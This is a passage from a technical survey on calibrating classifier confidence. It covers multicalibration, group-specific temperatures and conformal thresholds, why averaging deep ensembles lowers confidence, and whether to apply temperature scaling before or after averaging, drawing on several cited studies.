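In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary training, standard calibration methods and multicalibration on five tabular, two language and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, each containing more than 0.5% of the examples. They tested the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms that treat the problem as a two-player game and in theory need less data. They ran the algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data and 1,700 times on images and text.

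The table gives a smoothed version of ECE in the worst group. MEPS is a survey of medical spending, and isotonic regression fits one increasing function to all the probabilities without using the groups:

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
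| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 56-layer network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

Multicalibration clearly helped models that were initially badly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. For small neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration helped little or not at all on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, it reduced worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07. The best result there required holding back 40% of the training data for patching, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

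On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, at best from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression reduced it in four of the six and did better than both multicalibration algorithms on toxic comments. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying a standard method first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

Their tabular results may partly reflect the limited sensitivity of the measurements. MEPS has about 10,000 examples, so a group with 0.5% of them has 50, and even fewer in the test set. Sampling noise alone gives such a group a substantial measured error, and taking the maximum over many groups raises it further, so a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. The original algorithm's MEPS results also need careful interpretation. They are identical for all six kinds of base model, probably because the algorithm's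 best setting used all the training data for patching and left none to train the base model.

To guarantee that patches work on new examples, the original algorithm typically needs on the order of $1/(\alpha^4\lambda^{1.5})$ examples, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error and $\lambda$ is the width of the bins. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about five million, before constant factors. This number is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. These are worst-case guarantees, but Hansen and colleagues found that the algorithms overfit easily and were very sensitive to their settings.

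Reusing the training set to fit the calibrator is often a poor way to save data, because a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly makes few errors on them for the calibrator to correct. On credit-default data, reuse raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1. All the experiments used two classes. Tasks with many classes are harder still, because the amount of data needed usually grows exponentially with the number of classes.

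Newer algorithms are designed to remove some of these obstacles. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) present a method for very large datasets that doesn't require developers to list the groups. They report that it often improves log loss instead of harming it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) covers data without ordinary labels, such as data in which only some positive cases are labeled. Its method estimates what each cell's error would be with clean labels, then patches the cell with the largest estimate.

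### Groups learned from the data

If nobody has recorded the groups, an algorithm can search for parts of the data that need different corrections. Yang, Zhan and Gan do this with semantic-aware grouping in *Beyond Probability Partitions* (2023). They add a small layer that uses the network's features to assign each input to one of two groups, and train it together with a temperature for each group to minimise NLL. They then fix the groups and refit the temperatures on separate data. They repeat this from 20 random starting points and average the resulting probabilities. The predicted class never changes, because all 20 versions keep the order of the network's logits.

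Across nine combinations of network and image dataset, their method lowered ECE by an average of 5.0% relative to ordinary temperature scaling. When the method started from a more flexible form of temperature scaling, the relative reduction was 8.9%. The absolute gains were small. For a 19-layer network on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and for a transformer on ImageNet it stayed at 3.7%. Using more groups left fewer examples in each and led to overfitting.

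One learned group contained mainly cats, deer and dogs, so the method can find meaningful categories. But the main comparison measured ECE only on whole test sets. The groups that lower the overall loss also may not be the ones that matter to users, since a minority that makes up 1% of the data contributes little to that loss.

Related methods must also balance finer groups against having enough data in each group. *MT-CC* (2026), which calibrates networks that learn new classes over time, also learns the groups on one half of the validation data and fits their temperatures on the other. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) divides the inputs into regions and replaces each predicted probability with the average outcome for inputs in the same region with that probability. This is the same as calibrating all inputs together if there is only one region, and the averages become unreliable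 if there are too many.

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, instead measure how unusual an input is. Its atypicality is

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y),$$

which is high if the input is unlikely under every class. They estimate these probabilities by fitting a normal distribution to each class's features. Among predictions with similar confidence, the networks were more overconfident on atypical inputs, and a calibrator that took atypicality into account did better. In a study of skin lesions, it also improved performance across skin tones without using skin tone as an input.

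This works if the network represents minority examples differently from typical ones. But a network that relies on the background may represent a landbird over water much like an ordinary waterbird, so the picture would have low atypicality and receive little correction.

### Retraining on poorly calibrated examples

Shui, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping*, change the training instead of correcting the finished network. They first train an ordinary network and compute, for each training example, the absolute difference between its confidence and 1 if the prediction is right, or 0 if it is wrong. They sort the examples into four clusters by this difference. Then they train a second network with equal weight on every cluster, which gives the small cluster of confident mistakes much more influence than its size would. The second network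 uses focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so training does less to raise confidence on examples that are already easy.

Shui and colleagues tested the method, Cluster-Focal, on seven types of skin lesion and on predicting new brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis. They measured ECE with equal-mass bins in the worst group. When they divided patients by sex, this ECE fell by about 4% for skin lesions and 8% for multiple sclerosis. The F1 score also fell, by about 2% in both cases.

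The multiple sclerosis data came from 602 patients, with 30% (about 180) in the test set. Splitting the test set by sex or age leaves groups so small that sampling noise in ECE can be as large as the reported improvement. Averaging five training runs doesn't remove that noise.

Label noise could also mislead this method, as it does other methods that emphasise misclassified examples. If the first network confidently predicts the true class of a mislabelled example, that example is placed in the cluster of confident mistakes. Shui and colleagues did not test this.

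### Group thresholds for prediction sets

In November 2026, Octadion and colleagues compared group-specific calibration with robust training on Waterbirds and CelebA. They studied conformal prediction sets rather than confidence. A conformal method scores how poorly each class fits an input and returns every class whose score is below a threshold. The threshold is set on calibration data so that a chosen share of the sets, 90% in this study, contains the true class.

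They trained the last layer of four pretrained networks with five methods, four of which were designed to protect minority groups. The choice of method changed the worst group's coverage by up to 36 points when all groups shared one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. For an ordinary model on Waterbirds, switching to group thresholds raised the worst group's coverage from 51% to 85% without retraining. The result was similar when they retrained an entire 50-layer network.

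The reason is the same averaging that hides miscalibration in a minority. If the worst group makes up a share $\pi$ of the calibration data, and the shared threshold covers a fraction $F_w$ of that group and $F_r$ of everyone else, then

$$0.90 - F_w = (1-\pi)(F_r - F_w).$$

In Waterbirds the worst group had a share of 2.5%, so almost the whole difference in coverage came out of that group's 90%.

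Group thresholds work even though the groups depend on the unknown label, because the method decides separately whether each class belongs in the set. For a picture taken on land, it uses the threshold for waterbirds on land to test "waterbird" and the threshold for landbirds on land to test "landbird". This requires knowing only the background, which a simple classifier could usually predict. With the study's main score, worst-group coverage with predicted backgrounds was within 2 points of coverage with true backgrounds in 30 of 34 comparisons. Temperature scaling can't use a different temperature for each class in this way, because it must assign probabilities to both classes at once.

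The results support checking and adjusting reliability within groups after training, even if a model is accurate on its worst group. They don't show that group temperatures can replace robust training. A prediction set can reach 90% coverage by including both classes whenever the model can't distinguish them, but a two-class network must still give its predicted class a probability of at least 0.5.

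With ordinary training, the 50-layer network on CelebA classified only 42% of its worst group correctly. Group thresholds still achieved at least 88% coverage in every group, but no positive temperature could have brought the network's average overconfidence on that group below 8 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 85%, which removes this obstacle to calibrated confidence.

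## Why averaging several networks lowers confidence

An ensemble can reduce overconfidence without group labels or data from several domains. To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same kind of network several times on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different order, so the networks differ somewhat. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest average.

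### The confidence inequality

Suppose three networks give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in a two-class task. The third network predicts class B with confidence 0.8, so the networks' mean confidence is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.867. The ensemble averages their probabilities for class A, which gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.667, so it predicts A with confidence 20 percentage points below its members' mean.

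The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the members' mean. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$, and let $k^*$ be the class that the ensemble predicts. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k^*}}_{\text{ensemble's confidence}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_{m,k}}_{\text{members' mean confidence}}$$

because no member can give $k^*$ a higher probability than it gives to its own favourite class. The two sides are equal if every member predicts $k^*$. For example, members that give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a mean confidence of 0.8, and so does the ensemble. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only where members predict different classes.

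### Calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, worked out what this means for calibration. On a given dataset, let $C$ and $A$ be the members' mean confidence and mean accuracy, and let $C_E$ and $A_E$ be the ensemble's average confidence and accuracy. Averaging the inequality over all inputs gives $C_E \le C$. If the members are calibrated on average, so that $C = A$, and the ensemble is at least as accurate as its average member, then

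$$C_E \le C = A \le A_E.$$

The ensemble's average confidence is at or below its accuracy, and the two can be equal only if averaging changes neither. As Wu and Gales put it, if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated in this sense, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member.

They also derive a version for a single level of confidence, but it requires the stronger assumption that the members are calibrated on exactly the inputs to which the ensemble assigns that confidence. A member that is calibrated on its own bins might not meet this condition.

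Ensembles are usually more accurate than their average member, but not always. With two classes, if two members are right with confidence 0.6 and the third is wrong with confidence 0.9, the ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.43 and is wrong, even though two of the three members are right. In a minority group where members are usually wrong, averaging can lower accuracy further. For instance, if three equally confident members are each right 40% of the time on two classes and make their errors independently, the ensemble is right 35% of the time.

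The Brier score does come with a guarantee. Define the members' disagreement on an input as

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{m,k} - \bar p_k)^2,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$. The ensemble's Brier score is lower than the members' mean score by exactly $D$, whichever class is the true one. In the first example, $D$ is 0.218. If A is the true class, the members' mean Brier score is 0.440 and the ensemble's is 0.222. If B is true, the scores are 1.107 and 0.889. An ensemble can thus give better probabilities than its average member and still be worse calibrated.

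### El Niño forecasts

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, observed this with three unusually large ensembles of 100 networks each. They trained the 18-layer networks on climate simulations to forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Each network received three months of data on sea temperature, ocean heat and wind, and predicted which of four equally common states the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. They trained each ensemble on a different period and tested all three on separate simulations of the years 1850 to 1949.

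Averaged over all 24 months, every ensemble was more accurate than each of its members but had a worse ECE than almost all of them. The ECE was worse because the ensembles were underconfident, mainly in forecasts for the next few months. Their members were already well calibrated, so there was no overconfidence for averaging to remove. The ensembles were still fairly well calibrated, and temperature scaling brought their ECE back into the members' range.

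For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensembles were more accurate than their best member but had worse Brier scores and NLL. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the average member. The worse scores were partly a side effect of training one network to forecast all 24 months. When McAfee and Barnes trained a separate ensemble of ten networks for each forecast distance, the ensembles had the best scores but were still underconfident.

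### When lower confidence helps

Most image classifiers are overconfident, so lower confidence usually improves their calibration, as Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles on corrupted pictures. The effect on the calibration gap is

$$C_E - A_E = (C - A) - (C - C_E) - (A_E - A).$$

The ensemble's gap between confidence and accuracy equals the members' mean gap minus both the confidence lost and the accuracy gained by averaging. These two changes need not add up to the members' overconfidence, so averaging can correct too little or too much.

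Five networks in an ensemble that make every prediction on a two-class task with confidence 1, but are each right 80% of the time, are each overconfident by 20 points. If their errors are independent, the ensemble is right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 0.81, so it is underconfident by 13 points. If all five make the same errors, the ensemble has confidence 1 and is right 80% of the time, just like its members.

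The usual argument for ensembles under distribution shift is that members agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrains them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty in two:

$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 \;=\; D \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Bigl(1 - \sum_k p_{m,k}^2\Bigr).$$

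The left side is small when the ensemble puts most of its probability on one class. The last term is the same measure averaged over the members. In the example with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, disagreement contributes 0.218 of the 0.444 total, and the members' own uncertainty contributes 0.227.

Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted pictures for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on the shifted pictures, but only because the individual members were uncertain about more of them. Among pictures on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted ones. If members stay confident on a shifted input, they will probably also agree on it, and averaging will hardly lower their confidence. Abe and colleagues also found that a larger single network could match an ensemble's accuracy and calibration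 on shifted data.

The El Niño forecasts give a more favourable example. In simulations of future warming, the members' disagreement began to rise around 2040, as their forecasts got worse. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the individual members became slightly more confident even as they became less accurate, so only their disagreement indicated the loss of accuracy. McAfee and Barnes did not compare inputs with equal member uncertainty, so their result does not directly contradict Abe and colleagues' result.

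Even there, disagreement was a poor indicator of which forecasts had lost the most accuracy. Accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, but disagreement rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions.

### Members that share a spurious cue

Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same misleading cues. If every member of the ensemble behaves like the earlier two-cue classifier, which always follows the background, they all give the same probabilities and averaging changes nothing. The ensemble is still wrong on every conflicting picture, with a mean confidence of 0.858.

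Averaging helps if some members have learned to use the animal's shape instead. Suppose eight members see a landbird over water. Each predicts either "waterbird" from the background or "landbird" from the shape, with confidence 0.9:

| Members following the background | Mean member accuracy | Ensemble's prediction | Ensemble's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | wrong | 0.90 |
| 6 | 25% | wrong | 0.70 |
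| 3 | 62.5% | right | 0.60 |
| 0 | 100% | right | 0.90 |

With six members following the background, the ensemble still makes the error, but with less confidence. With eight, it gives no warning.

In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied the strength of such a cue. He placed black handwritten digits on small colour photographs and gave each digit its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to predict the label in training. A small $N$ makes the backgrounds easy to memorise. In the main test, he kept the backgrounds but reassigned the sets among the digits.

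The table gives accuracy in that test for a small network trained with squared error, averaged over 20 runs:

| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight members |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

The largest gain was 17.1 points, with eight backgrounds per digit (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). Most of it came from adding a second network. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the background's digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With one or two backgrounds per digit, predictions followed the background almost every time and averaging didn't help. With 32 or more, a single network was already over 91% accurate, which left little room for improvement.

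Ensembles did better when the background cue was missing than when it was misleading. With four backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight networks raised accuracy on unseen backgrounds from 45.7% to 67.6%. The networks presumably gave different wrong answers on new backgrounds but the same wrong answer on reassigned ones.

The benefit also depended on the training loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, accuracy at eight backgrounds per digit was about 38% for one network and 37% for an ensemble of eight. The largest gain at any $N$ was 5.3 points. At 16 backgrounds per digit, a larger network beat a two-member ensemble with about the same total number of weights by 25 points.

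Hidayat did not measure calibration, but the equation for the gap gives the minimum effect of averaging. Averaging can't raise mean confidence, so a 17.1-point gain in accuracy must lower the average calibration gap by at least 17.1 points. At four backgrounds per digit, the minimum reduction is only 4.6 points, although the networks are wrong far more often there.

### Clouded satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling and ensembles separately on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last was an untrained baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features, for four classification tasks. They then added artificial clouds at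 five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, and almost every model became overconfident.

A temperature fitted on 400 clear images did not help against the clouds. At severity 3, it changed mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on photographs. Ensembles of five linear classifiers did somewhat better, lowering mean ECE at severity 3 by about 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. But results varied widely between encoders, as these four examples show:

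| Encoder | Cloud severity | ECE, no remedy | Change with temperature scaling | Change with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Base | 3 | 0.44 | −0.022 | −0.093 |
| OLMo-Base | 5 | 0.62 | −0.025 | −0.182 |
| Clay V1.5 | 3 | 0.50 | +0.015 | −0.051 |
| Clay V1.5 | 5 | 0.73 | +0.017 | −0.153 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 | 3 | 0.59 | −0.066 | −0.026 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 | 5 | 0.70 | −0.057 | +0.027 |
| Swin-Tiny | 3 | 0.09 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
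| Swin-Tiny | 5 | 0.32 | +0.083 | +0.005 |

Even the largest improvement, for OLMo-Base, left an ECE of about 0.44.

These ensembles are a weak test of averaging because all five members share one encoder. If clouds distort the encoder's features, the distortion degrades every member's predictions. Fully trained linear classifiers on the same features would also be nearly identical, because their training loss has a single minimum. The predictions of separately trained networks could differ more.

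The changes in the table also don't measure the effect of averaging alone, because Lehmann and colleagues trained the ensemble members with a different optimiser from the single classifier. For Prithvi-v2-300 at severity 5, the ensemble's Brier score was 0.066 worse than the single classifier's. An ensemble's Brier score can't be worse than the average of its members' scores, so the members must have been worse on average than the single classifier. The 0.027 increase in ECE may therefore come from the training method.

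Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers. This roughly halved ECE on images with heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. As with the El Niño ensembles, lowering confidence was harmful where the original model was already well calibrated.

### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

There is little direct evidence on the calibration of ensembles under label noise, so most of what follows is inference. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) explains that the predictions of a flexible network trained with a proper loss move towards the frequencies of the recorded labels rather than the true labels. Ensemble members share this target, so averaging reduces the random differences between them but not the error they have in common.

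In the earlier example with 20% wrong training labels, a network that learns the label frequencies is 20 points underconfident. An ensemble of such networks is equally underconfident, and adding members doesn't help because averaging never raises confidence. The same holds for label noise in a minority that the network can recognise. If more than half of the minority's labels are wrong, the members all predict the wrong class.

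Averaging could help when networks memorise wrong labels and become overconfident on new inputs. If their errors on these inputs differ, averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, as in the example of five members with independent errors. But the networks all memorise the same wrong labels, so they may all misclassify a new picture that closely resembles a mislabelled one.

The closest experimental evidence comes from training methods that deliberately soften labels, such as Mixup, which blends images and their labels. Like random label noise, softening moves some of a label's weight to other classes. Wen et al. (2021), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that ensembles and label softening can each lower confidence, and that using them together makes the underconfidence worse.

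### Unequal benefits across subgroups

In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied whether averaging helps all groups equally. They trained 1,000 networks and combined them into ensembles of ten, for 15 combinations of task and group based on chest X-rays and photographs of faces. The ensembles always outperformed their average member, but some groups often gained more than others.

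In one task, the networks had to tell whether a person was at least 40 years old. Averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but the ensemble recognised more of the older men and no more of the older women, which widened the gap between those two recognition rates by 1.7 points. It did mistake fewer young women for older ones.

Schweighofer and colleagues traced the unequal gains to disagreement among ensemble members. This disagreement differed clearly between groups in tasks where one group gained more, but hardly differed in tasks with equal gains. They confirmed this with a task on telling T-shirts from shirts, in which one group's inputs showed the same picture twice and the other's showed two different pictures of the same class. Members disagreed more on the second group because they could rely on either picture, and only that group benefited from averaging.

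The group that was already better off doesn't always benefit most. Schweighofer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ko and colleagues that found only positive effects on subgroups. However, most of Ko and colleagues' experiments defined the groups by class, such as the classes with the lowest accuracy, rather than by attributes such as age or sex.

The evidence on calibration is more limited. The ensembles had lower ECE than their members on every task, but ECE was measured on whole test sets, where calibration errors in different groups can cancel. The equation for the calibration gap suggests that averaging could help some groups more than others. Suppose the members are overconfident by 8 points in both a majority and a minority. In the majority they often disagree, so averaging lowers confidence by 5 points and raises accuracy by 3, which removes the gap. In the minority they rely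 on the same misleading cue and rarely disagree. If averaging lowers confidence by only 1 point there and leaves accuracy unchanged, the ensemble is still 7 points overconfident.

Developers can partly check for this using unlabelled examples from each group, because the loss of confidence depends only on the members' predictions. Measuring the change in accuracy requires correct labels from that group.

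## Temperature scaling and ensembles together

Averaging lowers confidence by an amount that depends on how often the members disagree, so an ensemble can end up overconfident or underconfident. Temperature scaling can correct this. Developers can scale each member before averaging or scale the average afterwards, but the order that works better on data like the training data often works worse after a shift.

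### The two orders

To scale first, a developer fits a temperature $T_m$ for each of the $M$ members on the calibration set and then averages the scaled probabilities:

$$p^{\text{first}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\bigl(z_m(x)/T_m\bigr).$$

To scale last, the developer averages the unscaled probabilities and fits one temperature to the result. The average $\bar p$ has no logits of its own, but the logarithms of its probabilities can take their place, which gives

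$$p^{\text{last}}_k(x) = \frac{\bar p_k(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j}\bar p_j(x)^{1/T}}.$$

Temperature scaling after averaging never changes the ensemble's predicted class, but scaling the members before averaging can, because it changes how much each member influences the average. In an earlier example, two members were right with confidence 0.6, but a third that was wrong with confidence 0.9 outweighed them. If the third member's temperature is 3 and the others' is 1, its confidence falls to 0.68 and the ensemble gives the true class 0.51, enough to predict it correctly.

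The two orders also treat disagreement differently. Here is the effect of a temperature of 0.5 on two inputs in a two-class task:

| Members' probabilities for class A | No scaling | Scaling first | Scaling last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

When the ensemble members agree, it hardly matters whether temperature scaling is applied before or after averaging their predictions. If they disagree, scaling each member first preserves most of the uncertainty, because lowering the temperature only moves the ensemble's confidence towards the share of members that predict the class, for example two thirds if two of three members predict it. Lowering the temperature after averaging pushes the confidence towards 1.

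### A trade-off between familiar and shifted data

Wu and Gales showed that averaging calibrated members usually gives an underconfident ensemble. Scaling each member before averaging therefore tends to leave some underconfidence on in-distribution data. Scaling the averaged prediction instead removes it. After a shift, accuracy usually falls further than confidence, and the underconfidence left by scaling members first offsets part of the resulting overconfidence.

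These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off, assuming that both orders give the same predictions:

| Test data | Accuracy | Confidence, scaling first | Gap | Confidence, scaling last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.92 | 0.87 | −5 points | 0.92 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.80 | 0.83 | +3 points | 0.89 | +9 points |

If a share $s$ of inputs is shifted, the average size of the gap is $5 - 2s$ points with scaling first and $9s$ points with scaling last. Scaling last therefore gives a smaller gap on average when less than about 45% of the inputs are shifted.

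The size of the shift matters too. If accuracy fell only to 0.88 and the confidences stayed as in the table, scaling first would leave the ensemble 5 points underconfident on the shifted data, and scaling last would leave it 1 point overconfident. Scaling first mostly provides a margin of caution, which may be too large or too small because the method doesn't detect the shift.

### The case for scaling last

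Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend applying temperature scaling last, after combining the networks' predictions. They studied small datasets, on which single networks are often badly calibrated but training many takes little compute. In their main experiments, they used 1,000 or 5,000 labelled images per task and kept 50 to 500 for calibration. They trained 30 networks on the rest with Mixup and repeated the calibration with 50 different calibration sets.

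Mixup had already made many of these networks underconfident. Averaging them without temperature scaling improved the Brier score and NLL considerably but made ECE much worse. Scaling the average could halve the ECE compared with the unscaled ensemble, and it did better than scaling the networks before averaging on most measures and datasets. The best temperature for the average was below 1 in every experiment, so scaling it raised confidence.

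The pattern doesn't depend on small datasets or Mixup. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on all of CIFAR-100 without Mixup:

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, no scaling | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single networks, scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble, no scaling | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble, scaling first | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
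| Ensemble, scaling last | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Scaling the members before averaging them produced well-calibrated members but a badly calibrated ensemble. If this ensemble was underconfident at every level, its mean confidence was its accuracy minus its ECE, or 78.4 − 13.2 = 65.2%. The members' mean confidence was close to their accuracy of 70.8%, so averaging lowered confidence by roughly 5 or 6 points while raising accuracy by 7.6. NLL and the Brier score were also worse than with no scaling, so the harm is not specific to ECE.

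In one test that did involve a shift, they trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with Mixup and tested them on images with added noise. ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the unscaled ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble with scaling last. So scaling last can work on shifted data, at least when the unscaled ensemble is still underconfident, as this one probably was. But the test didn't include scaling first, so we can't tell from it which order is better after a shift.

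Another of their results suggests that scaling last might fail on a population with more unfamiliar pictures, which would need a higher temperature. They measured how far each CIFAR-10 test picture was from the nearest training picture, using features that a network had learned without labels. As distance increased, the networks' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so overconfidence grew.

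### Eight datasets with realistic shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared the two orders on shifted data. They used eight image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | Subclasses |
| Entity30 | 30 broad categories | Subclasses |
| CameLyon | Tumour detection in tissue | Staining of the samples |
| CXR | Healthy or diseased chest X-rays | Scanner, population and disease frequency |
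| RETINA | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | Scanner, population and disease frequency |
| EMBED | Four levels of breast density | Scanner |
| iCam | 182 classes of wildlife photographs | Location and class frequencies |
| DomainNet | 345 categories | Photographs replaced by drawings, paintings and other images |

On each dataset, six kinds of network were trained from scratch and four or five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were fine-tuned. Using five training losses for each made 420 models. Each ensemble combined three models drawn at random from this pool, so it could mix architectures. ECE and the Brier score were measured.

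Ensembles were better calibrated than single models under shift, regardless of the calibration method, and the advantage was especially clear in the Brier score. Temperature scaling each member before averaging their predictions consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling after averaging. On in-distribution data, scaling after averaging gave the lower ECE on five of the eight datasets, including Living17 and Entity30. Roschewitz and colleagues consider scaling before averaging the better compromise overall.

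Fine-tuned foundation models were considerably better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that this advantage came from pretraining, not larger size. The best results in the study came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models whose members were scaled before averaging.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Roschewitz and colleagues found another way to make the confidence of single models more conservative. They added texture photographs, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. They gave each texture photograph a label that spread the probability evenly over all $K$ classes, then chose the temperature with the lowest loss on the combined set.

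The effect on the temperature follows from the loss. With $\beta = 1/T$, the derivative of a texture image's loss with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\sum_{k} p_{ik}(\beta)\,z_{ik} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} z_{ik}.$$

The first term is an average of the logits that gives larger logits more weight, and the second is their plain average. The difference is never negative for a positive temperature, so every texture image either raises the temperature or leaves it unchanged. The textures contain no information about the real shift and only make the classifier less confident on every input.

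This nevertheless improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a newer method that computes a separate temperature for each image. However, using textures often worsened calibration on in-distribution data, for example on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays.

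With ensembles, the same textures often made calibration worse. They raised ECE on shifted data for RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and raised it even more on in-distribution data. When the members are scaled before averaging, this is likely because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lower it too far. The textures also made calibration worse when scaling came after averaging, which this explanation fits less well.

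Changing the training loss had a similar drawback. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes, with a penalty on confident predictions. Without scaling, this halved the ECE of single models on Living17 and Entity30 compared with ordinary training. Unscaled ensembles of such models were also better calibrated under shift, but often worse calibrated on in-distribution data. When they applied a calibration method after training, no loss was consistently better than the ordinary one.

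### Why the recommendations differ

The two studies recommend opposite orders, but their results are mostly compatible. Rahaman and Thiery, who recommend scaling last, compared the orders only on in-distribution data. Roschewitz and colleagues also often found scaling last to be better on in-distribution data, but they prefer scaling first because of their results on shifted data.

The ensembles also differed in size, with 30 members in one and 3 in the other. Averaging the predictions of 30 networks gives the same result as averaging those of every three-network ensemble drawn from them. By the confidence inequality, the large ensemble can't be more confident than the small ones are on average. With calibrated members, an ensemble of 30 will therefore usually be more underconfident than an ensemble of three, which makes scaling members before averaging look worse.

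### One temperature fitted to the ensemble

It is also possible to scale the members before averaging but choose their temperature for the ensemble's benefit. All members share one temperature, the value that gives the averaged prediction the lowest NLL:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\bigl(z_m(x_i)/T\bigr)_{y_i}\right].$$

Rahaman and Thiery also tested this joint method. It left the members slightly overconfident, so their average was nearly calibrated, and it performed about as well as applying temperature scaling last.

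Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared joint scaling with separate temperatures for the members. They held out 5% of the available data to fit the temperatures in the results below, which are ECE on in-distribution test data:

| Task | Members | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 4 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
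| NCI1, graphs of chemical compounds | 4 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Covertype, forest types from map data | 8 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AG News, topics of news articles | 8 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

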